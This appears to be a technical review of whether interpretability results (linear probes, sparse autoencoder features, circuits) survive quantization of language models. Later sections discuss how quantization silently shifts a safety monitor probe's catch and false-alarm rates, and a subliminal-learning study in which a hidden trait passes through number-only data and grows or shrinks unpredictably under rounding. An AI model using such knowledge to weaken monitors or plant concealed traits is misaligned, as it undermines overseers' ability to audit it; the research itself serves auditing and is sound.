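Duan uses a correlation of 0.9 as the threshold for survival, so a feature fails once the variance of the noise exceeds about 23% of the signal's variance (r ≈ 0.23).

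If a probe's scores for true and for false statements each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the two averages are 3 apart, the probe's AUROC is 0.983. Adding 23% to the variance within each class lowers it only to 0.972.

This comparison slightly favours the probe, because the gap between the classes also counts as signal. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the total variance of the scores is 3.25, and noise with a variance of 0.76 lowers the correlation between old and new scores to 0.9, Duan's threshold for failure. The AUROC is then 0.945, so the probe would still rank a true statement above a false one about 19 times in 20. Any noise lowers the correlation, but AUROC falls only when the noise moves a false statement above a true one.

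The same formula can also estimate the added noise from a drop in AUROC. At 4 bits, the AUROC of the exit probe on Qwen3 fell from 0.987 to 0.985. If the probe's scores were roughly normal, quantization added only about 5% to their variance within each class. This probe's direction therefore received less noise than many of Duan's features, so the choice of score does not fully explain the disagreement.

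One likely reason is that the Qwen3 probes read an average over all the tokens of a reply, while Duan compared strengths token by token. If a property holds throughout a 100-token reply and the noise is independent from token to token, averaging reduces the noise variance to a hundredth. Real errors are less independent, so the benefit is smaller.

Tests can also disagree because probes and SAE features are selected differently. Researchers train probes for properties they expect to find and tend to keep the ones that work, whereas an SAE's dictionary includes many weak features. In Gemma at 6 bits, only 5% of the features in the quarter with the lowest peak strengths survived, compared with 92% in the quarter with the highest. The strongest features did nearly as well as the probes.

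The SAE itself can also amplify small errors. Google's SAEs for its Gemma models use an activation function called JumpReLU, described in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), the report on the Gemma 3 versions. JumpReLU leaves a feature's strength unchanged if it is above that feature's threshold and sets it to zero if it is below. If the threshold is 1 and rounding lowers a strength from 1.05 to 0.95, the SAE outputs 0 instead of 1.05, so an error of 0.1 becomes a change of 1.05.

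The pattern in Duan's results would fit this. Applying the formula above to the median correlations gives a typical feature's noise as a percentage of its signal variance.

| Bits | Gemma, layer 12 | Pythia, layer 4 | Pythia, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 11 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 23 | 13 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 65 | 39 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 392 | 147 | not tested |

Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding error in the weights, which should quadruple the variance of the noise. It does at Pythia's layer 2, but in Gemma the variance only about doubles from 8 bits to 7 and again from 7 to 6. Jumps in feature strength at the SAE's threshold would produce this, because doubling the error pushes about twice as many tokens across the threshold but leaves the size of each jump the same. If so, part of the damage in Gemma comes from the way the SAE switches features on and off, and would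 not affect a linear probe on the same activations. Correlating feature strengths before the threshold is applied would settle the question, but nobody seems to have done this.

AUROC also ignores constant shifts in the scores, which matter when a probe is used as a monitor. Suppose the probe above screens messages, with its threshold set so that 1% of harmless messages trigger an alarm. The probe then catches 75% of harmful messages. If quantization lowers every score by one standard deviation, the probe catches 37% of them. If quantization raises every score by the same amount, 9% of harmless messages trigger an alarm. The AUROC is 0.983 in all three cases. AUROC also understates the harm from noise here, since the extra 23% of variance raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.8%.

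Scoring features one at a time could also understate the damage. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that small, heavily quantized models still write rare words that they can no longer define. Duan found that most failing features are only blurred, so the paper suggests that a model can still use each blurred feature but combines them less reliably. If a definition needs ten features and each is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. This is a hypothesis, and the paper did not test it by examining the models' activations.

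### When a few coordinates dominate the score

The best evidence that frozen SAEs still work on quantized models is that their fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) stays flat in Gemma 3. However, FVU gives the most weight to the coordinates with the most variance. If activations have one coordinate with variance 10,000 and a hundred with variance 1, an SAE that reproduces the high-variance coordinate perfectly and loses all the others has an FVU of 100/10,100, or about 0.01, which is usually read as explaining 99% of the variance.

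The Gemma 3 SAEs left only about 0.4% of the variance unexplained (an FVU of 0.004), probably because much of Gemma 3's variance is easy to reconstruct. SAEs on the residual stream of Gemma 2 leave far more unexplained. One that chanind-goodfire trained on Gemma-2-2B at full precision left 18.5% (*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*). It would be surprising if Google's newer SAEs were over forty times better at reconstruction.

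Gemma 3 also has exceptionally large activations, some too large for FP16. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) used cosine similarity to compare how twelve models represent emotions. The base version of Gemma 3 1B had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.25 with the other eleven, including its chat version. The paper concludes that a few directions dominate this model's residual stream so heavily that cosine similarity measures mostly noise. Dominant directions would also explain why Google's SAE could still reconstruct the activations of a pruned Gemma 3 that had stopped working.

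In most models, the variance is less concentrated in a few coordinates. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average (1 to 17% across models), and the top five held about 19%. In such a model, an SAE that reproduced only the top five coordinates would leave about 81% of the variance unexplained, an FVU of about 0.81, so an FVU of 0.004 would be strong evidence of a good reconstruction.

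A few tokens can also dominate the score. In chanind-goodfire's measurements, activations at the start of a sequence were 13.7 times as long as ordinary ones in Gemma-2-2B and 54.8 times as long in Qwen2.5-3B. In a text of 1,024 tokens, that position would account for about 16% of the total squared length in Gemma and 75% in Qwen. McDougall and colleagues exclude such special tokens when they compute FVU, but *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* does not mention doing so.

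None of these sources gives the variance of each coordinate in Gemma 3 4B or 12B, so the evidence is indirect. But the flat FVU doesn't show whether the features survived. If each small coordinate in the example carries one feature, noise equal to 23% of the variance of each of the hundred would bring every feature to Duan's threshold, but would be only 0.23% of the total variance. Both the SAEs' own error on Gemma 3 and the change that quantization made were larger than that.

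Researchers could easily check for this. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) measures the share of total variance held by the single largest coordinate. For nine text encoders with a few dominant directions, removing the top ten directions raised cosine similarity's average score, measured as a rank correlation, from 0.324 to 0.417. For encoders without dominant directions, the same step lowered the score by 0.014. An SAE study could similarly report the FVU with and without the largest coordinates, or standardize each coordinate before computing the FVU.

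Averages over tokens can hide damage even when no coordinate dominates. Chanind-goodfire trained SAEs while storing the training algorithm's running averages in 8 bits, so the quantization applied to SAE training and not to the language model. These SAEs were indistinguishable from full-precision ones on 113 probing tasks, but their reconstruction error was 23 times as large on sequence-start tokens, which had been left out of training.

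### Quantizers at the same number of bits

Most of the studies in which findings survived at 4 bits used NF4, GPTQ or AWQ, which are finer than Duan's quantizer. Much of the difference comes from group size. *VR-SparseQuant* (2026) compares quantizers with 4-bit weights in small groups.

| Quantizer | Activations | Perplexity, groups of 16 | Perplexity, groups of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 16-bit | 8.31 | 8.34 |
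| RTN | 16-bit | 8.37 | 8.43 |
| RTN | 4-bit | 8.67 | 8.86 |

With groups this small, AWQ's advantage over RTN is only about 1%. Rounding the activations as well costs 4 to 5%.

No published work appears to track the same SAE features across several quantizers at the same number of bits, but the quantizer's effect can be roughly estimated. Giving each ordinary-sized group of weights its own scale, instead of using Duan's channel-wide scales, improves accuracy about as much as adding one bit. GPTQ's smaller accumulated error, reported in *FuTransformer*, adds the equivalent of about another half bit. A 4-bit GPTQ copy of Gemma would therefore preserve between 28% and 51% of its features, the shares Duan found at 5 and 6 bits.

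Perplexity suggests the same range, since NF4 raised Gemma 3's perplexity by an amount between the increases Duan measured on Gemma-2-2B at 6 and 5 bits. These comparisons could be quite inaccurate, because they mix different models and texts and Duan's Gemma ran under unusual conditions. Still, they suggest that a better quantizer would remove much, but far from all, of the damage Duan found at 4 bits.

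The choice of quantizer also can't explain why quantization affected probes and features so differently, because the Qwen3 probes still worked after 4-bit round-to-nearest (RTN) quantization. Testing a frozen SAE on Gemma-2-2B with four or five quantizers would show how much the choice of quantizer does explain, and the model is small enough to run on a single processor.

### Reusing an SAE or training a new one

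A researcher with a quantized model can apply the original model's SAE to it or train a new one. The old SAE's features are already labeled, and each can be compared directly between the two models, but the SAE can describe the quantized activations only through directions it learned from the original model. A new SAE fits the quantized activations better, but its feature numbering is unrelated to the old SAE's, so the researcher has to match its features to the old ones or label them again.

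The most direct comparison of these options comes from Gupte and colleagues, who write about compressed models in general but tested only pruned ones and left quantization to future work. In their pruned Gemma-2-2B, Google's original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the residual stream at layer 12, and an SAE trained on the pruned model explained 88.3%. The gap was wider at the output of that layer's feed-forward network, where the original SAE explained 63.1% and the new one explained 75.0%.

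Better reconstruction did not always bring better features. Gupte and colleagues also used RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can change one attribute in the model's answers, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. At the feed-forward output, the original SAE scored higher on all six pairs of entity type and attribute, for example 0.55 against 0.19 for cities and their countries. In the residual stream, each SAE scored higher on three pairs. These results show that explained variance is a poor way to choose between SAEs. They are not clear evidence for reusing the original SAEs, because Google's SAEs may have had more training.

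In *Does Quantization impact Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models?*, Masti, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained separate SAEs on 16-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama 3.2 1B. Each SAE had 16,384 features and was trained on layer 12's feed-forward activations from 50 million tokens of text. The two copies solved almost the same share of school mathematics problems (40.5% for the 16-bit copy and 39.6% for the 4-bit copy), but 43% of the features in the 16-bit copy's SAE never fired, compared with 65% in the 4-bit copy's.

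Most of this gap, which looks like a large loss of features that the benchmark missed, came from how the first type of SAE trains. When Masti and colleagues used TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each token, the shares fell to 0.4% and 0.6%, and the gap shrank from about 3,500 features to 28. However, the TopK limit may not have been in force during the measurement, because an SAE that keeps 32 of 16,384 features should give zeros 99.8% of the time, but the paper reports 76 to 77%.

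Masti and colleagues also found one feature in each SAE that responded to most numbers, and they concluded that quantization did little harm to the model's overall representation of tokens. That conclusion is plausible, but one matching feature is weak evidence for it.

SAE reconstruction error can also be misleading, as an informal experiment on a two-layer model shows. The experiment compared SAEs trained separately on the original model and on its 8-bit and 4-bit copies. The 8-bit results were only slightly worse than the original's. The 4-bit copy had broken down, but its SAE had the lowest reconstruction error because the broken model's activations were easier to reconstruct. Over 80% of that SAE's features almost never fired.

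Even two SAEs trained on the same model learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a feed-forward part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both. TopK SAEs depended more on the starting values than the older type that penalizes the total strength of the features.

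The overlap between two SAEs trained separately on the original model is the baseline for measuring quantization's effect. If those two share 30% of their features, and an SAE trained on the quantized model shares 28% with one trained on the original, quantization has had almost no detectable effect. Masti and colleagues trained only one SAE of each type on each copy of the model, so they didn't have this baseline. Starting the quantized and original models' SAEs from the same values doesn't solve the problem, because it can inflate the match among rare features, as it may have done for Borobia and colleagues.

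In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in an independently trained SAE. The features that reappear carry most of the signal needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others, the unstable features, have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text, but as a group they reflect structure that recurs between runs. For example, two SAEs might describe the same plane with different pairs of axes. If one pair is rotated 45 degrees from the other, no axis in one pair has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with any axis in the other.

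A study that retrains SAEs should therefore train at least two on the original model and compare the stable features, or the spaces that groups of features span. McDougall and colleagues have released SAEs trained from several random starts for some layers of Gemma 3.

As a compromise, an SAE trained on the original model could be trained further on the quantized model's activations. This would let it adapt while keeping most features matched to their old labels. The SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 were made in a similar way, by training the base models' SAEs further on chat text. For comparing the quantized model with the original, the frozen SAE is still the better choice, because any difference then comes from the language model.

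### Testing a model that fits only when quantized

A researcher who can run a 70-billion-parameter model only at 4 bits may want to know whether a finding also holds at 16 bits. The best test would be to load the original weights from disk one layer at a time and process a few hundred texts, which is slow but may be possible if the weights are public. Otherwise, a smaller model from the same family can serve as a stand-in.

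1. Check that the quantized copy works. Measure its perplexity on ordinary text, with the beginning-of-sequence token in place, and compare it with a published figure for the original. Record the quantizer, the group size, the precision of the activations and any rotation.

2. Choose a smaller model that fits at 16 bits, and quantize it with the same software and settings. Run both versions on the same text. Apply the same kind of probe or SAE, frozen, at several depths, including the relative depth of interest in the large model.

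3. Measure how much of the variance the largest coordinate holds. If the share is large, standardize the coordinates before computing cosine similarity or FVU. Score the first token of each text separately.

4. For each probe, report the AUROC and the false-alarm rate at the original threshold. For each SAE feature, report the correlation itself as well as whether it passes 0.9, and compare strong features with weak ones.

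5. Estimate the noise floor. Run the 16-bit model twice, recompute probe directions on two halves of the data, and compare SAEs with different random starts if the study trains new ones.

6. Return to the large model and make a second 4-bit copy with a different quantizer, then compare the two copies.

Comparing two quantized copies of a model lets a researcher estimate how closely they agree with the original without running it. If the copies add independent noise to a feature, the correlation between them equals the product of their correlations with the original. With equal noise in both, a correlation of 0.81 between an NF4 copy and a GPTQ copy implies that each has a correlation of √0.81, or 0.9, with the original. Two quantizers that round the same weights will make some of the same errors, so this estimate will tend to be too high. The researcher can measure by how much by using a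 smaller model and comparing both copies with the original directly.

A smaller model is an imperfect stand-in for a large one. Quantization often damages small models more, as in Llama-3.1 at 2 bits, and the test would then overstate the damage to the large model. But Gemma 3's log-loss rose more under NF4 at 12 billion parameters than at 4 billion, so the researcher should test two smaller sizes where the family has them. If a probe or feature fails in the smaller models, or its results differ between the two large copies, the researcher should apply the finding only to the quantized copy. A monitor on that copy also needs a new alarm threshold, set with labelled examples run through that copy.

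## Whether circuits survive, and which parts of the model are most sensitive

Probes and SAEs read the activations at one point in a model, so their output doesn't depend on which components produced those activations. Suppose heads A and B both write a truth signal into the residual stream along the same direction. At 16 bits, A supplies 90% of the signal and B 10%, and in the 4-bit copy the shares are reversed. A frozen probe scores every statement as before. But switching off A, which removes 90% of the signal in the original, removes only 10% in the copy.

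### Finding the same circuit twice

A direct test would be to find a circuit in the 16-bit model, repeat the search on the 8-bit and 4-bit copies, and compare the results. A good candidate is the circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task called indirect object identification (IOI). *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) recommends it as a reference for measuring what compression changes, because researchers have already identified its 26 attention heads in GPT-2. Some detect the repeated name, some copy "Mary" to the output, some suppress that copying, and some are backups that take over when the copying heads fail.

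Researchers look for such circuits with activation patching, which replaces an activation with the matching one from a run on an altered text. Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC) does this for every edge, a connection that carries one component's output to another, and removes the edges whose effect on the model's output is below a threshold. The remaining edges form the circuit, which is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour when all other edges carry activations from the altered text.

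A comparison of circuits has to measure faithfulness as well as shared components. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which circuits shared 90% of their components with the reference circuit but had a faithfulness of only 51%, or even 0%, because they lacked a few essential ones.

No published study appears to have run this whole test on a model quantized with a common method. *PAHQ* comes closest at 8 bits, although its purpose was to make ACDC faster. Wang and colleagues rounded GPT-2's weights and activations from 32 bits to an 8-bit floating-point format, ran ACDC, and measured how well ACDC separated the edges of the known IOI circuit from the other edges.

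| Kept at 32 bits | AUROC for edges | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| The head under test | 0.96 | 0.85 |

With everything in 8 bits, ACDC did little better than chance. It recovered nearly the whole circuit when the head under test was kept at 32 bits, with the other heads in 8 bits and the feed-forward parts in 16 (last row). The circuit therefore probably survives 8-bit rounding of the heads, and the failure was probably in the measurement. ACDC depends on small differences, and between 8 and 16 this 8-bit format can represent only whole numbers. If patching an edge adds 0.4 to an activation of 8, the sum rounds back to 8, so ACDC measures no effect and removes the edge.

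At 4 bits even this method failed, with an accuracy of 0.06 compared with 0.54 at 8 bits. Wang and colleagues again attribute the failure to the loss of small differences, but their experiment doesn't show whether the circuit was lost or the method failed to measure it. The common 4-bit quantizers round only the weights, so a researcher could convert an NF4 or GPTQ copy of GPT-2 back to 32 bits, rounding errors included, and run ACDC on it without this problem. The search would be quick, since ordinary ACDC took Wang and colleagues 99 minutes on GPT-2.

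The best current evidence at 4 bits is coarser. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters complete facts such as a country's capital. They set the residual stream to zero at one layer and one token position at a time, and recorded how far the probability of the right answer fell. The 4-bit GPTQ copy of Llama-3.1-8B depended on the same layers as the original and on the same position, the last token of the subject. This held even for facts that the original got right and the copy got wrong.

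Copying the original model's activations at that position into the quantized models restored much of the right answer's probability at 4 bits, so the later layers could still turn the original activations into an answer. At 2 bits it did not, and the map of important positions had lost its structure.

These maps locate a computation by layer and token, but two circuits that use different heads in the same layer would produce the same map. Together with the *PAHQ* result, the maps make it likely that a working quantized model carries out a computation in broadly the same layers and at the same tokens. Whether a 4-bit copy uses the same heads and edges is still untested.

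### Damage that the output hides

Backup heads make a model's answers a poor guide to the state of its circuits. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this mismatch on the IOI task in Pythia models. They rounded only the heads that retrieve the right name, then compared the drop in these heads' support for that name with the change in the model's output. They measured both as the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John", where logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

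In Pythia-410M, rounding ten heads to 4 bits removed 1.70 logits of their direct support for the right name, but the logit gap at the output shrank by only 0.54. In experiments that switched the heads off entirely, such compensation came from heads that normally suppress the right name, which did so less, and from other components, which added support for it.

That test used a deliberately poor quantizer. With a better one, the share of the lost support that reached the output was 55% in Pythia-410M and 91% in Pythia-12B, though it didn't rise steadily in between. In the OPT family, it was 41% at 125 million parameters and 98% at 6.7 billion. A small model can therefore give normal answers despite circuit damage that would show in a large model's answers. Anyone who uses a small model as a stand-in for a large one and checks only its answers could miss this damage.

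The better quantizer did little damage in the first place. In Pythia-1.4B and 2.8B, the lost support stayed below 0.5 logits however many retrieval heads Gupta and colleagues rounded, compared with a normal gap of more than 4. But these experiments left the heads that compensate in full precision, whereas ordinary quantization rounds them too.

Changed answers are also hard to interpret. Rababah and colleagues quantized four models with the program llama.cpp and measured what they call correctness agreement, the share of all questions that both the original model and its quantized copy answer correctly. The results below are percentages on ARC, a set of school science questions.

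| Model | Original right | 8-bit right | Original and 8-bit right | 4-bit right | Original and 4-bit right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1 | 62.8 | 57.3 | 62.0 | 57.3 |
| Vicuna-7B | 59.4 | 69.9 | 51.0 | 69.3 | 50.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 80.8 | 71.0 | 67.8 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1 | 64.2 | 62.0 | 64.5 | 61.9 |

The highest agreement in the paper is 68.2%, for Mistral at 6 bits, and the paper calls the remaining 31.8% the "flip rate". Agreement here counts only questions that both models got right, so the 31.8% wrongly includes questions that both got wrong. The original answered 80.8% correctly and the 6-bit copy 71.0%, so 12.6% of the questions went from right to wrong and 2.8% from wrong to right, for a total of 15.4%.

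Even this probably overstates the effect of quantization. Accuracy changes sharply between the original and the 8-bit copy, but hardly at all between 8 and 4 bits. Mistral's perplexity on WikiText-2 rises by 26% at 8 bits and by only another 1% at 4. Rounding error should do most of its damage at the lower precision. The pattern would make sense if the original was tested with different software or settings from the copies. Comparing the 8-bit and 4-bit copies with each other would avoid this problem, but the paper compares each copy only with the original.

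### Damage layer by layer

An informal experiment in July 2026 examined whether quantization does most harm in the layers where a probe finds a signal. The author trained probes for parts of speech, named entities and short phrases at every layer of BERT, then rounded one layer at a time and measured how much accuracy each signal lost at the layer where its probe was normally most accurate. The loss came from rounding that layer or the ones just before it. In Qwen2.5-3B, the best layers were 4 for phrases, 8 for parts of speech and 11 for entities, and the author reports that 25 to 32 of the 36 layers could be rounded coarsely without harming a signal.

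That last result follows from the design, because a layer cannot change the activations of the layers before it. Rounding layers 12 to 36 therefore has no effect on a probe at layer 11, and the 25 and 32 are just 36 minus 11 and 36 minus 4. The more informative result is that, among the layers that could do harm, those close to the best layer did the most. This rests on one random seed and simple labelling tasks, and the author doubts that it would hold for general-knowledge questions.

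The results differ when researchers measure the model's final answers. Zhou and colleagues rounded models to 4 bits from the first layer upwards. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, accuracy dropped sharply after the first few layers were rounded, while in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B it declined smoothly. Keeping the first two layers at 8 bits corrected 68% of the errors that 4-bit rounding had introduced in Llama and 67% of those in Mistral.

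Some of those errors must have been so marginal that any change in rounding could have reversed them, and protecting two other layers would have shown how many. But rounding one layer at a time also did the most harm in the early layers of these two models, so those layers probably are fragile. Chen and colleagues found that the new errors in a layer tend to oppose those from earlier layers, so the harm from rounding each layer alone need not add up to the harm from rounding them all.

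*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places the damage in the last layers instead. On 9,696 factual recall queries, Qwen2.5-7B answered 63.3% correctly at 16 bits, about the same at 8 bits, and 60.1 to 60.7% with three 4-bit quantizers (GPTQ, AWQ and bitsandbytes).

To trace the loss, they scored each feed-forward neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer. They used the 300th-highest score in the original model as a cutoff and counted how many neurons in each copy exceeded it. The counts fell after quantization, mostly in the last layers. Like Singh and Sajjad's counts of salient neurons, they do not show whether the same neurons were involved. Summed by layer, the neurons' contributions fell most in the final two layers of Qwen2.5-7B, but in Llama-3-8B they fell most in the middle-to-late layers and rose in the final ones.

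This does not necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues. If rounding the early layers weakens a signal, the late neurons that depend on it will contribute less, even if their own weights are exact. Restoring only the early layers to 16 bits and scoring the late neurons again would show how much of their loss comes from rounding the early layers.

Some of the paper's other results seem to come from faults in the tests. The 4-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-14B recalled 25.2% of the facts, and the original recalled 73.1%. But on questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?", the same copy scored 23.3% and the original 24.7%. Llama-3-8B scored 4.5% on the combined questions at 16 bits and 19.6% under AWQ, an improvement that rounding is very unlikely to cause.

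### Queries, keys and values

An attention head has four weight matrices. The query matrix produces a vector for the current token, the key matrix produces one for each token the head can attend to, and the dot products of the query with the keys determine where the head attends. The value matrix determines what the head copies from those tokens, and the output matrix adds the result to the residual stream. In the circuit that continues "the cat sat", quantization errors in the query and key matrices could make a head attend to the wrong word, while errors in the value and output matrices would distort what it copies from the right one.

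Rababah and colleagues conclude that queries and keys are the most sensitive to quantization. If so, quantization would tend to change the connections in attention-based circuits, not just add noise to them. In their four models, the distributions of query and key weights changed most, especially at 3 and 2 bits, while those of value and output weights stayed stable until 2 bits. They compared the distributions' skewness, kurtosis and other statistics, none of which measures how the changes affect the model. Llama.cpp's usual 3-bit format also stores value and output matrices in more bits than queries and keys, which could produce this difference by itself.

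Tests of function give the opposite result. Dewage, Pensky and De Silva (2026), in *Component Type, Not Reconstruction Error, Predicts Attention Quantization Sensitivity*, rounded one attention matrix at a time in nine models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and measured perplexity. At 3 bits, value matrices caused the largest share of the damage in seven models, between 38 and 51%, and query matrices did not cause the largest share in any. Among matrices of the same type, the size of the rounding error explained only about 4% of the variation in damage (the median across models and types), so weight statistics alone predict sensitivity poorly.

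Zhou and colleagues found much the same with facts. They took the prompts that the original model answered correctly but the 4-bit copy did not, then rounded one type of matrix at a time throughout the model. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that the model still answered correctly.

| Model | Queries and keys | Values | Outputs | Last feed-forward matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 54 | 89 | 50 |
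| Mistral-7B | 90 | 66 | 90 | 46 |
| Qwen3-8B | 71 | 69 | 79 | 64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76 | 61 | 82 | 70 |

Rounding the values did more harm than rounding queries and keys together, although in Qwen3 the difference was small. Dewage and colleagues suggest that the softmax function absorbs many errors in queries and keys, while errors in values pass straight through. Suppose a head attends over 100 tokens, 99 of which score 0. If the remaining token scores 12, an error that lowers its score to 11 reduces its share of the attention from 99.9% to 99.8%. If it scores 5, the same error reduces its share from 60% to 36%. Rounding should therefore change attention patterns less in heads that attend sharply to one token than in heads that spread their attention. Circuit researchers could check this by comparing each head's attention patterns before and after rounding.

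### Protecting the weights that a task uses

If a task depends on a small part of the model, keeping that part in high precision should preserve the task. Xiao, Sung and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Circuit Quantization*, apply this idea to single weights. They run examples of the task through the model and compute the gradient for each weight, which is how fast the loss changes as the weight changes. Each weight's score is

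|weight| × |gradient| × |rounding error|.

A weight of 0.34 that rounds to 0.3, with a gradient of 2, scores 0.34 × 2 × 0.04, or about 0.027. The method keeps roughly the highest-scoring 0.35% of weights in 16 bits and rounds the rest with GPTQ. The accuracies are percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at about 2 bits on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. SliM-LLM is a rival method that gives more bits to important blocks of weights.

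| Method | Average bits | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 73.5 | 66.5 |
| GPTQ | 2.00 | 2.9 | 26.8 |
| SliM-LLM | 2.125 | 20.1 | 34.8 |
| Task-Circuit Quantization | 2.10 | 36.1 | 49.2 |

At 3.1 bits, the method kept 96% of the original model's MMLU accuracy. As with super weights, a tiny share of the weights matters far more than the rest. But Xiao and colleagues use "circuit" to mean a set of weights that affect a task, and their score does not map a circuit in the usual sense, because a weight that needs no rounding scores zero however much the task depends on it. The chosen weights are also not all specific to a task. On the humanities part of MMLU at 2 bits, the method beat SliM-LLM by 12.7 points when both used humanities questions as calibration data, and by 7.2 points when both used general text.

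*CircuitKIT* (2026) tested whether more faithful circuits better identify the components a quantizer should protect. It compared nine ways of choosing those components in models with 3-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The quantized models' retained performance correlated with faithfulness at 0.73 when faithfulness was measured by setting activations to zero. The correlation was only 0.23, and not significant, when faithfulness was measured by patching in activations from other text. The comparison has only nine data points, but it suggests that a circuit can pass the usual patching test and still be a poor guide to what quantization will damage.

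The damage may not be confined to a small circuit. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) rounded activations to 4 bits, then patched full-precision activations back into attention heads. Restoring individual heads recovered part of the lost performance on continuing repeated text, but only restoring many heads together did so on retrieving information from the prompt. In Qwen3-1.7B, keeping the ten most important heads at 8 bits recovered 34% of the loss on the paper's diagnostic tasks, while keeping ten random heads at 8 bits recovered none.

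## Whether a preserved direction means preserved behaviour

An auditor who finds an unwanted tendency in a 16-bit model may want to predict how strongly its 4-bit copy will act on it. The copy may not behave as the original did, even if it keeps the internal direction linked to that tendency. In the Qwen3 experiment with hostile users, the internal state and the replies moved together at 4 bits, but Masud and Shefa (2026), in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*, describe a case where they did not.

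### A hidden preference for pandas

The experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from training data that never mentions it. Masud and Shefa told one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the teacher, to prefer pandas and had it continue 30,000 number sequences. They kept only the clean lists of numbers and fine-tuned two fresh copies of the model, the students, on 7,500 of them, using a different random seed for each student. They trained two control models the same way on numbers from a teacher without the panda instruction.

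They then asked every model for its favourite animal in 50 ways and averaged the probability that the answer began with "panda". A student's net strength is its panda probability minus the two controls' average under the same quantization. For the first student, this was 53.1 − 17.3 = 35.8 points at 16 bits and 60.9 − 16.9 = 44.0 points under 4-bit HQQ, which is 1.23 times the 16-bit value.

The two 4-bit quantizers, HQQ and NF4, used groups of 64 weights and rounded the same layers. Both left the output layer, which turns the final activation into a score for each possible token, in 16 bits. Their rounding errors differed in size by about 4%. Paired numbers in this table are for the two students.

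| Version | Panda probability, controls (%) | Panda probability, students (%) | Net strength relative to 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 17.3 | 53.1, 55.8 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 8-bit HQQ | 17.1 | 56.5, 56.9 | 1.10, 1.03 |
| 4-bit HQQ | 16.9 | 60.9, 66.9 | 1.23, 1.30 |
| 4-bit NF4 | 18.1 | 27.9, 29.5 | 0.27, 0.30 |

The preference hardly changed at 8 bits. At 4 bits, it grew under one quantizer and weakened by more than two thirds under the other, while the controls stayed near 17%. The comparison isn't useful below 4 bits, because 3-bit HQQ lowered even the untrained model's panda probability from 17% to about 3%, and 2-bit HQQ produced no valid answers.

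### Rearranging the rounding errors

Since the errors were about equally large, Masud and Shefa tested whether their arrangement mattered. They took each model's 4-bit HQQ errors, this time including the output layer, and added them to the 16-bit weights in three ways: unchanged, with every sign reversed, and shuffled at random within each group of 64. For example, a shuffle might reorder three neighbouring errors of 0.02, −0.04 and 0.01 as −0.04, 0.01 and 0.02.

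They also trained two "explicit" students on the teacher's ordinary replies about pandas. These students learned so quickly that Masud and Shefa stopped the training after nine steps, when the students' panda probability was about 51%, close to that of the subliminal students.

| Errors added | Panda probability, controls (%) | Relative net strength, subliminal | Relative net strength, explicit |
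|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 17.5 | 1.33, 1.40 | 1.16, 1.19 |
| Signs reversed | 11.8 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.72, 0.74 |
| Shuffle 1 | 10.8 | 0.93, 1.11 | 0.95, 0.90 |
| Shuffle 2 | 16.7 | 0.26, 0.22 | 0.80, 0.64 |
| Shuffle 3 | 15.8 | 1.52, 1.58 | 1.02, 0.92 |
| Shuffle 4 | 10.2 | 0.52, 0.86 | 0.98, 0.82 |

Although the error sizes stayed the same, the subliminal preference ranged from 0.22 to 1.58 times its original strength. An auditor therefore can't predict from the size of the rounding error whether a trait will grow or shrink. Masud and Shefa add that the controls barely changed, but this is true only of shuffles 2 and 3, where the students changed most. In the other two shuffles and the sign reversal, the controls fell to between 10 and 12%, so those errors also affected models that never had the trait.

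The shuffles also make it doubtful that HQQ generally strengthens such preferences and NF4 weakens them. Both results lie within the range that random rearrangement produced, so each may be due to chance in how the errors were arranged in this model. The second student adds little independent evidence, because each quantizer made much the same errors in both students. Fine-tuning changed the weights so slightly that each student's errors closely matched those of the model before fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of 0.88 under HQQ and 0.96 under NF4.

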